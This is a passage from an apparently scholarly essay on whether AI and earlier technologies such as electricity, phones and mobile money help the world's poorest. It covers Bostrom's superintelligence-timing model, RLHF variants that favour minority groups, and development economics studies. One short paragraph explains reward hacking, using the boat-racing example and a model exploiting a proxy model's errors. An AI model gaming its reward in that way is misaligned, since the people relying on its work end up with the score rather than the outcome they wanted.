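Bostrom's model also leaves out people not yet born. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the view that only existing people matter, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out.

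Jones points out that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse. Both prioritarian views also treat these alike if everyone faces an equal risk. Counting the people who would otherwise have lived later avoids this, but it doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91, because many later generations would live longer too and the population would be larger. Someone whose main concern is the worst-off can reject that result, since a larger population of happy people doesn't help anyone who is badly off.

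In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection, that Bostrom's surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that poor people have accepted the risk, and they may refuse it even if they have the most to gain.

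A majority vote wouldn't fully protect the worst-off either, because nine-tenths of humanity could outvote the poorest tenth. People who die while the world waits may never have agreed to wait, so delay needs a justification too. Neither group has much say at present, because a few company leaders and governments largely set the pace. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity should. Growiec and Prettner add that the leaders of AI companies are probably less averse to risk than most people and may feel that competition forces them to take the gamble, neither of which has anything to do with the poor.

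## Can an AI system be aligned to the worst-off?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act on the goals or values that people want it to have. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical question of how to put values into a system from the normative question of which values to put in. He doubts that engineers can settle the first and leave the second for later, because their methods suit some values better than others. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, which suits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how to train such a system to respect rights, or to aim only for everyone to have enough. Maximin should be one of the easier rules to build in, because it maximises the condition of the worst-off.

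Choosing the values is difficult because reasonable people disagree about morality, and a developer who builds in one moral theory imposes it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel considers three fairer ways to choose. We could start from principles that people in many cultures already accept, such as human rights, though rights to food or health care have much less support in practice than rights against violence. We could combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure. Or we could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

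Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The strongest form of this demand is the difference principle. If applied worldwide, it leads to his suggestion that AI might have to benefit the worst-off to count as aligned, though he doesn't claim people would go this far. He also expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that helps run schools or hospitals.

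### Experiments behind the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested what people choose. They recruited 2,508 participants in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus of up to £1.50. The other three members were bots, although most participants believed they were people. Some fields had far fewer trees than others, so one position in the group was severely disadvantaged.

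Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richest fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose behind the veil, before they learned which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards. The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

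| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with moving figures | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

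The two large studies give the best estimate, an odds ratio of 2.6. If 40 per cent of people who know which field is theirs choose to help the disadvantaged, about 63 per cent of people behind the veil would do so.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose now. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have gained by switching. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66 per cent kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Most participants who had chosen the largest harvest and would now have gained by switching did switch, whether they had chosen behind the veil (29 per cent kept their choice) or had known their field (33 per cent).

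People behind the veil might help the disadvantaged because they think it fair, or because they fear ending up in the worst field. Weidinger and colleagues favour the first explanation. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for only 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair. Study 4 is also consistent with self-protection, because the veil still had an effect when the group contained nobody else to be fair to.

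The wording of the rules seems to matter too. In study 5, the effect disappeared when participants saw charts of who would get what, without a description that mentioned disadvantaged players. The studies also left out a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total, which some earlier experiments had found to be popular. So they show that the veil moves people towards the worst-placed when the only alternative is the largest total, but not that people prefer maximin to a guaranteed minimum.

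### How training combines people's preferences

The standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. This gives them a reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance.
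3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model.

People often disagree about which answer is better, and fitting a single reward model combines their preferences even if no one has thought about how to combine them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under idealised conditions, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is essentially the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that takes no account of how badly any particular group does.

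Pooling everyone's choices can also hide a good compromise. In an example adapted from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half of the users value a long answer at 1, a medium one at ½ and a short one at 0, and the rest value them the other way round. Any two lengths then split the users evenly, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices gives all three the same score. The language model may then give only long answers, which leaves half of the users with 0. If developers keep the two groups' choices separate, they can see that a medium answer gives everyone ½.

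Developers also need more than one choice from each person. Halpern and colleagues point out that if everyone makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care which of two answers it gets looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. A rule that protects the worst-off has to treat these two populations differently. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

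### Raising the lowest group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fitted a separate reward model for each group of users and then trained the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. Write π for the language model, π_ref for the reference model, and F_u(π) for the average reward of group u from π's answers. The aim is to find the model

π* = arg max_π { min_u F_u(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

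The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. The objective is maximin with groups in place of individuals and rewards in place of well-being.

Developers don't have to know the groups in advance, only how many to look for. They start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, refit each reward model to its own users, and repeat until the groups settle. They then train the language model in rounds, each time finding the group whose average reward is currently lowest and adjusting the model to increase that group's reward.

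To show why this might help, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent, which is worse than chance for the minority. They also proved, for a simplified model, that single-reward training must fall short of what is best for a group by a minimum amount that grows as the group gets smaller or its tastes become more distinctive.

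They then trained Tulu2-7B, a small language model, and had GPT-4 compare its new answers with its old ones. The table shows how often the new answers won for three pairs of groups. The second number in each cell is for the group that is the minority in the last column.

| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
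| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The minority does 0.8 to 8 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward fitted to groups of equal size, though a test of only 50 questions can't reliably detect differences of a few points. The gain is 10 to 15 points over a single reward fitted to lopsided data, but that comparison isn't fair because the MaxMin-RLHF models apparently learned from groups of equal size.

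### When the minority is very small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank. When they repeated one of the original experiments, the minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. The method is designed to help the group with the lowest reward, but it has to estimate what that group wants from the group's own choices. The error in that estimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, so the error for a group that supplies 1 per cent of the data is about ten times what it would be if the group supplied all of it.

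Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, uses what the groups have in common. It describes the preferences of group u as

θ_u = B w_u,

where the columns of B are traits that any group may care about, such as brevity or correctness, and w_u says how much group u cares about each. Everyone's choices help to estimate B, so a small group's own choices are needed mainly to estimate a few weights. The method then maximises the lowest group's reward as before.

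Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, and the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. For the mathematics problems, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority long step-by-step explanations, and both groups cared somewhat about correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score.

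| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF in every review test and in the mathematics tests with the smallest minorities, but MaxMin-RLHF did better in mathematics when the minority supplied at least 15 per cent of the data. Both scored well below a model trained on the groups' true preferences, which scored 0.808 and 0.415.

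The remedy also depends on the groups having something in common, as they did by design in both tasks. A farmer who needs spoken advice in a rarely written language, about a crop no other user grows, may want things that the majority's choices reveal very little about.

### Weights and floors

Developers can also favour some people when they decide whose preferences to ask about. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a common way to save money, in which an AI model guesses most people's preferences from their profiles and developers pay for real answers to only some of the comparisons. The guesses are better for some people than for others. Let Uᵢ be a measure of how accurately the training data represent person i, equal to 1 if they contain no errors. Ding and colleagues choose the questions that most increase

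J = w₁(U₁ + ε)^ρ/ρ + … + wₙ(Uₙ + ε)^ρ/ρ.

This is Atkinson's formula with ρ = 1 − γ, a small constant ε and a weight wᵢ for each person. Lowering ρ gives more priority to people the data represent badly, while raising wᵢ lets the developer prioritize anyone they consider especially important, however well the data represent that person.

They tested this on simulated people from four regions, with real answers to 20 per cent of the comparisons. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people raised accuracy for that group by 9 to 10 percentage points. It also sent them more than a third of the questions and lowered average accuracy for everyone else. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. There was little inequality to correct, since accuracy started at about 77 per cent for this tenth and about 82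 per cent for the average person.

The weights mattered even less after Ding and colleagues trained language models on the data. In the two regions where they compared four settings of the weights and ρ, no measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences changed by more than 0.13 points. Picking informative questions mattered more. With a fifth of the real answers, their method achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement a full set would have brought.

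Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set a floor on each person's welfare instead. They measure welfare from a zero point, which is what the person would get from a model that chooses at random, and maximise total welfare while keeping everyone at or above the floor. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted total in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight. Setting the floor at the highest level everyone can reach gives maximin.

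They applied the method to the preferences of 2,387 people about language models' answers. Maximising total welfare and ordinary RLHF both left some of these people worse off than random choice would have. Floors limited this harm, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mostly because satisfying a few people's preferences meant large losses for everyone else. Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies here too, since a small benefit to these few can outweigh much larger losses to the rest.

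### A low reward is not a low income

For all these methods, the worst-off are the people whose preferences the model satisfies or represents least. They are not necessarily poor, and in the mathematics experiment they were people who like long explanations.

Suppose a language model has two groups of users, farmers who live on 2 dollars a day and investors who live on 400. The developer can choose between three versions of the model.

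| | Farmers' reward | Investors' reward | Farmers' daily income | Investors' daily income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | $2 | $400 |
| Version 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | $2 | $400 |
| Version 3 | 0.45 | 0.42 | $3 | $400 |

MaxMin-RLHF selects version 2 if we ignore the penalty for drift. Investors have the lowest reward in version 1, and version 2 serves them better at the farmers' expense. Version 3 gives farmers advice they find tedious, but it raises their income by half. Maximin applied to income selects version 3, which has the lowest total reward of the three.

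Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. This is roughly the group with the least definite preferences. A group of rich people who hardly care which answer they get could therefore count as worse off than a group of poor people who know exactly what they need.

Rewards are also hard to compare between groups. If we add 10 points to every score in one group's reward model, the model still predicts the same choices, but the group may no longer have the lowest reward. Developers have to choose a zero point for each group's scale, just as analysts must before they use a prioritarian score. Wojtowicz and colleagues use random choice as the zero point, which is reasonable. But this leaves open how large a unit is for each person, and someone who answers more consistently will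 seem to care more.

Even when a model distributes something that people need, the people whose preferences count may not be those who need it. Wojtowicz and colleagues also use data on how participants would allocate donated kidneys and food. A welfare floor in these cases protects the participants' preferences about who should get the kidneys or food, whether or not the participants need either.

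Low reward and low income may still be correlated. Many of the poorest people have no internet access, so they probably supply very little of the data, and models may serve them badly as a result. But developers would have to check this. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the AI model's first guesses were slightly more accurate for simulated people from Africa (81.9 per cent) than for those from Europe (81.5 per cent). The preferences were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about real Africans, but in these tests a rule that favoured badly represented people would not have favoured Africa.

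### What would the materially worst-off need?

A developer who wanted to align a model to the materially worst-off would first have to identify them. Preference data don't usually include people's consumption or health, and collecting this information from very poor users could put their privacy at risk. With it, the developer could use Ding and colleagues' weights to favour poor people directly. The model would then represent their preferences better, which might help them, but it would still aim to give answers they like.

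To train the model to raise living standards, the developer would need to know how its answers affect them. A trial could compare villages with and without the model, but it might take a year or more and would give only one result for the whole model. RLHF needs a judgement on each of many thousands of answers, so the developer would probably have to train a second model to predict the effect of each one. The language model could then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

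Gabriel gives a well-known example of this kind of failure, in which an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. The lowest recorded income would be a particularly dangerous score to maximise, because it can rise when the poorest people die or drop out of the survey.

Most of what an assistant does also has no direct effect on the poorest. When it helps an accountant in Toronto with a spreadsheet, no answer it could give would make a farmer in Malawi better off. Whether the farmer benefits depends much more on whether the assistant works in the farmer's language, runs on a cheap phone and costs little. The company that makes the assistant decides these things, and changing the reward model wouldn't affect them.

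The standard is easier to apply to a system that allocates something. Suppose a benefits agency is choosing between two fraud-detection systems, one that would wrongly stop payments to 2,000 poor claimants and one that would wrongly stop payments to 200. The agency can see who would be harmed and compare the designs before using either. Strict maximin gives no reason to prefer the second system, since somebody ends up with nothing under both. Here too it makes more sense to look at the least advantaged group than at the single worst-off person.

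### Who would choose the weights?

Every method of combining people's preferences gives each person a weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in ordinary RLHF, the weights depend on who the labellers are. Under their assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and following that labeller's choice. A company that hires most of its labellers in rich countries therefore gives poor people a low weight, perhaps without noticing.

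Researchers who make the weights explicit mostly leave others to choose them. Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as "externally specified". Wojtowicz and colleagues treat who should choose the weights as a governance question, which they don't address. Ding and colleagues leave the choice to the application's developer. Their example is a teaching assistant that gives more weight to pupils who like guided questions, and their method doesn't require developers to favour the poor.

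Publishing the weights would create a new problem if people could gain by misreporting their preferences. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a group gets more attention when the current model seems to serve it badly, so its members may have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe procedures under which nobody can gain by lying. In one, the model in effect follows a randomly chosen person's preferences, which can be very bad for a minority that cares deeply about something when the majority leans slightly the other way.

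A vote on the weights would be more legitimate than a company's own decision, but only if the poorest people took part. So far they have had little say in such matters. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI in which Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Companies and private industry had produced the largest share of the documents.

### Is distribution a task for a model?

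The difference principle applies to the institutions that Rawls called the basic structure of society. Within fair institutions, people are largely free to pursue their own aims. One could therefore object that governments should tax the owners of AI and support the poor, while a model should simply do its job well.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel replies that AI is already part of the basic structure. Algorithms help decide who gets parole, welfare payments, public housing and loans. These decisions profoundly affect people's chances in life, and small disadvantages can add up until some people have to accept whatever terms they are offered. He concludes that an AI system used this way must not make the worst-off worse off, whatever its other benefits. Ideally, it should also leave them as well off as any alternative design could.

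Gabriel doesn't think redistributing money afterwards is enough. A later payment may not restore the self-respect of someone a system has treated as a suspect, and some harms are easier to prevent than to repair. He cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's example of credit scoring. A system that labels someone a bad risk makes their loan more expensive, which makes them more likely to default.

Philosophers disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only those that can legally coerce people, which leaves out private companies, while others judge by how profound an institution's effects are. On the narrower view, the difference principle covers a government's benefits algorithm but not a company's chatbot. Gabriel thinks the case for extending the principle beyond key social and economic institutions is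 inconclusive, but that any AI system the public uses must at least be compatible with just institutions.

His reply seems right for systems that allocate benefits or loans, where the design determines who loses. It is much weaker for a general assistant. If an AI agent negotiating rent for a landlord gave priority to the worse off, it would have a reason to concede to a poor tenant, and the landlord would soon switch to a different agent. A tax on landlords avoids this problem because they can't escape it by changing software. Voters can also see what the tax costs and repeal it.

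The objection assumes, however, that a government can do the redistributing. There is no world government, so a poor country can't tax a model's foreign owners the way a rich country can tax its own. Having the model redistribute instead would raise a similar problem, because nobody has the authority to decide on everyone's behalf how it should weigh different people's interests. Companies have to decide which languages to support and what to charge in poor countries anyway, and they can consider the poorest when they do so without giving a model the task of redistributing anything.

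## Did earlier general-purpose technologies reach the poor and raise their incomes?

Steam power, electricity and the telephone all reached poor countries, but often decades late, and people there used them much less than people in rich countries did. Even when a technology reaches a country, its poorest people may not benefit. The evidence on poor households is mixed and comes from a few technologies in a few places, while the evidence on countries covers two centuries and most of the world.

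### Two measures of how a technology spreads

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the intensity of use is how widely the country uses it after that. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both from diffusion curves, which plot how much of a technology a country uses each year relative to the size of its economy. On a logarithmic scale, the curves for a given technology have nearly the same shape everywhere. A longer adoption lag shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down.

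If we leave out the terms for wages and nationwide trends, the curve for a technology invented in year τ is

ln(use / GDP) = a + bt + k ln(t − τ − D),

where t is the year, D is the country's adoption lag and a is the height of its curve. The numbers b and k are the same for every country. The last term rises steeply when the technology arrives and then flattens. Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reached one country after 10 years and another after 40. In 1950 the last term is growing four times as fast in the second country, which has had the technology for 10 years and not 40. Comin and Mestieri can therefore infer the date of arrival from how quickly a curve is flattening, even if the records start later. After many years the curves run parallel, and the gap that remains between them reflects intensity of use.

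They applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, and about 65 per cent of the country-technology pairs gave usable estimates. The average lag was 42 years. Countries outside the West, a group that here includes Japan and Australia, on average used the technologies 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries. The table gives some of the estimates, with intensity converted from logarithms.

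| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Typical intensity (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

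The gap between how quickly new technologies reach Western and non-Western countries has narrowed. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the others, while one invented in 1983 took 11 and 14 years. But the gap in how intensively countries use technologies has widened. On similar trend lines, non-Western use falls from 55 per cent of the Western level to 24 per cent.

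The trend in intensity is less regular than these two figures suggest. In the table, intensity is lowest for technologies from the late nineteenth century, and the gap is smaller for computers and phones. In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, Comin puts internet use in the median non-Western country at about a third of the Western level, which is also higher than the trend line implies. Comin and Mestieri considered whether intensity fell abruptly around 1860, but found that a steady decline fitted the data better. Poor countries clearly use most modern technologies much less than rich ones do, but we can't assume that the gap will be wider for each new technology than for the last.

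### The income gap between countries

In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. To see how much of this change came from technology, Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of how late countries adopted technologies, and how much they used them, into a model of economic growth. Newer technologies are more productive in the model, so countries that adopt them late or use them little fall behind. The modelled income gap grows by a factor of 2.9, which is about 75 per cent of the actual increase. They didn't choose the estimates to match the history of incomes, so the agreement is evidence for their account.

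The late arrival of technologies accounts for about half of the income divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, these delays shrank, which by itself would have narrowed the income gap, but differences in how intensively technologies were used more than offset this. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

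Even as the gap widened, average income outside the West rose almost fivefold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 18.5-fold in the West. The divergence matters to the worst-off mainly because it suggests how much more they could have gained.

Comin and Mestieri don't explain why use diverged. Their single figure for intensity combines the effects of taxes, trade barriers, missing roads, scarce credit and anything else that keeps a technology from spreading. Comin conjectures that the main cause is knowledge. People learn to use new technologies partly by using older ones, so countries that industrialised early keep extending their lead. He doubts that political institutions are the cause, because those of rich and poor countries have become more alike while their use of technology has diverged.

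National figures also hide the condition of the poorest people. Comin and Mestieri put the average lag for electricity at 47 years, but in 2014, 132 years after its invention, only 12.6 per cent of rural Kenyan households had it. A country's intensity of use can double because families in the capital buy second cars. Average income can hide the condition of the poorest in the same way, as Ravallion's estimates of the consumption floor showed.

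### British workers during industrialisation

Britain was the first country to adopt the machines of the Industrial Revolution, but its workers' wages rose slowly for decades. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, as that period was ending.

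In Allen's explanation, new machines raised the demand for capital by making investment more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Savings in Allen's model come from property owners, so it took decades of high profits to build up enough capital to equip the whole workforce with the new technology. Once there was enough, wages grew along with output.

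Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer data and found a smaller gap. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by 16 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. On these figures, workers gained little mainly because productivity grew slowly, by less than 0.4 per cent a year until 1830.

Crafts also objected to how Allen had calculated labour's share of national income. If w is the money wage, p the price of what the country produces, Y output and L the number of workers, then

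labour's share = (w/p) / (Y/L).

Allen had to use the cost of living for p because no annual index of the price of British output existed yet. The two prices diverged when exported goods such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. With the price of output in the formula, labour's share of income rises slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. The share going to profits still rises, but the landowners' share falls instead of labour's.

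This rightly corrects the claim that capitalists took the workers' share, but it matters less for judging how badly off the workers were, which depends on what their wages could buy. Crafts keeps the earlier estimates of slow growth in purchasing power, but reports two rival estimates of 35 and 46.5 per cent growth from 1780 to 1840. Historians still disagree about how long the pause in growth lasted and whether there was one.

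The slow growth in wages may also have been an achievement. Britain's population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770, and Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have reduced wages by about 25 per cent. Still, someone who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80 by 1840, so if we judge by whole lives, the large gains after 1840 went to other people. An average wage also leaves out people who had no wage, who were probably among the poorest.

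### A randomised offer of electricity

Historical comparisons can't easily separate the effect of a technology from everything else that changed at the time. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) avoided this problem in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* by randomly choosing which communities in western Kenya would be offered discounted connections to the electricity grid. They studied 2,289 households in 150 communities that already had a transformer nearby. Households in half of the communities had eight weeks to accept a price below the usual $398. The other communities served as a control group, in which hardly anyone connected.

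| Price offered | Households | Increase in share connecting |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 380 | 95 percentage points |
| $171 | 379 | 23 percentage points |
| $284 | 380 | 6 percentage points |

Nearly everyone accepted a free connection, but even a 57 per cent discount left most households without electricity. Lee and colleagues estimated from these choices that a connection was worth $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost about $739 per household even if the whole community connected at once, and $1,226 on average in the projects the experiment paid for.

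Poor people may have a use for electricity even when their demand for connections is low. Someone who would gladly pay $171 over several years may be unable to raise it in eight weeks, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that lack of credit could make their estimate too low. But about 16 and 32 months after households were connected, they found no meaningful effects on the households' economic circumstances or health, or on children's test scores. This was also true of households connected for free, so the result can't be explained by a lack of money to pay for the connection.

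Thirty-two months may be too short for the effects to appear, however, and the service was poor. Connections took seven months on average, and supply was unreliable afterwards. The experiment also tested only the effect of connecting homes, so it provides little evidence about electricity for factories or about what a region gains when a national grid first reaches it.

### Why other studies of electricity disagree

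Earlier studies had found much larger effects. The economist Taryn Dinkelman estimated that rural electrification in South Africa raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, in places where only about 7 per cent of women had worked. Governments don't choose which places to electrify at random, so Dinkelman compared steeper and flatter areas. Connecting homes costs more on steep land, so flatter areas were more likely to get electricity for reasons that seem unrelated to jobs. But Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, point out that roads also cost more to build on steep land. Some of the apparent effect of electricity may be an effect of roads.

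Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, studied an Indian electrification programme that reached more than 400,000 villages. Eligibility depended partly on population, so they compared villages just above the cut-off with similar villages just below it. The programme greatly expanded access to electricity but had limited economic effects after three to five years. By their estimates, full electrification makes small villages worse off once its cost is counted, but earns a return of 33 per cent a year in large ones. It is therefore hardest to justify the expense by economic gains in remote hamlets, where we might expect to find many of the poorest people.

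Households in rural Rwanda still used little electricity up to ten years after the grid arrived, so more time alone may not bring the benefits. For *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues returned to 41 communities and found that only 51 per cent of households had a connection. Among those living directly under the power lines, the share was 82 per cent, hardly more than in 2015. The median connected household used 4 kilowatt-hours a month, mostly for lighting and charging phones, and only 4.5 per cent of connected households used an appliance to earn money. Utility records for 147,074 rural households elsewhere in Rwanda also show low use that didn't grow over time.

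Masselus and colleagues had no comparison group without electricity, so they couldn't measure its effect on incomes. But a few light bulbs and a phone charger seem unlikely to have raised incomes much. They conclude that the economic case for extending the grid to such places is weak, and that fairness may be a better reason to do it.

How much this counts against electricity depends on what we measure. The UN's index counts a lack of electricity as a deprivation in itself, and a child who can read in the evening without breathing kerosene smoke is better off even if the family earns no more. But the same money might have helped the family more if spent on something else.

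VoxDev's *How communities benefit from rural electrification in Africa* (2025) suggests that the largest benefits of electrification in much of Africa may come from connecting community services such as clinics and schools, which can help people who never get a connection at home. In the Rwandan sample, ten of eleven health centres and 21 of 26 primary schools had electricity, but 30 per cent of the communities had no school or health centre to connect.

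### Phones and the price of fish

Mobile phones in the fishing villages of Kerala, in southern India, are one of the clearest success stories. Without phones, fishermen at sea couldn't know the price at each beach market, so they usually sold at the nearest one. On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two markets within fifteen kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without any fish.

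Phone companies put up towers whose signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, followed 300 fishing boats at 15 markets as service spread along the coast. Fishermen began calling several markets before choosing where to land. Price differences between markets fell by more than three-quarters, and waste, which had been 5 to 8 per cent of the catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 per cent on average, and the price consumers paid fell by 4 per cent.

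People without phones gained as well. Owners of large boats had most of the phones. Once those boats began taking their fish elsewhere on days with a big catch, the small boats could sell all of theirs. But the benefit to consumers was tiny compared with their total spending, and we can't tell from Jensen's averages how much the poorest crew members gained.

Srinivasan and Burrell went back to Kerala and interviewed 80 people in the fishing industry for *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015). They found no reason to doubt Jensen's main result, but argued that it depended on unusual local conditions. In many fishing communities, a buyer lends a fisherman the money for a boat, and the fisherman must then sell to that buyer at whatever price he offers, so knowing that another buyer pays more doesn't help him. In northern Kerala, cooperatives and government-run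 societies had largely freed fishermen from such ties by investing in boats and organising auctions. Boats there could also land at several beaches, which steep seabeds and rough surf made harder in the south. Jensen had noted that tied loans could prevent these gains, but the aid programmes that copied the idea elsewhere didn't always check for such loans.

### Mobile money and fast internet

M-PESA, which began in Kenya in 2007, lets people store money on a basic phone and send it by text message. Local shopkeepers act as agents who exchange cash for electronic money. For *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Suri and Jack surveyed Kenyan households between 2008 and 2014 and compared places where the number of agents had grown quickly with places where it had grown slowly. They estimated that access to M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of Kenyan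 households, out of poverty. The effects were larger for households headed by women, and many women moved from farming into business.

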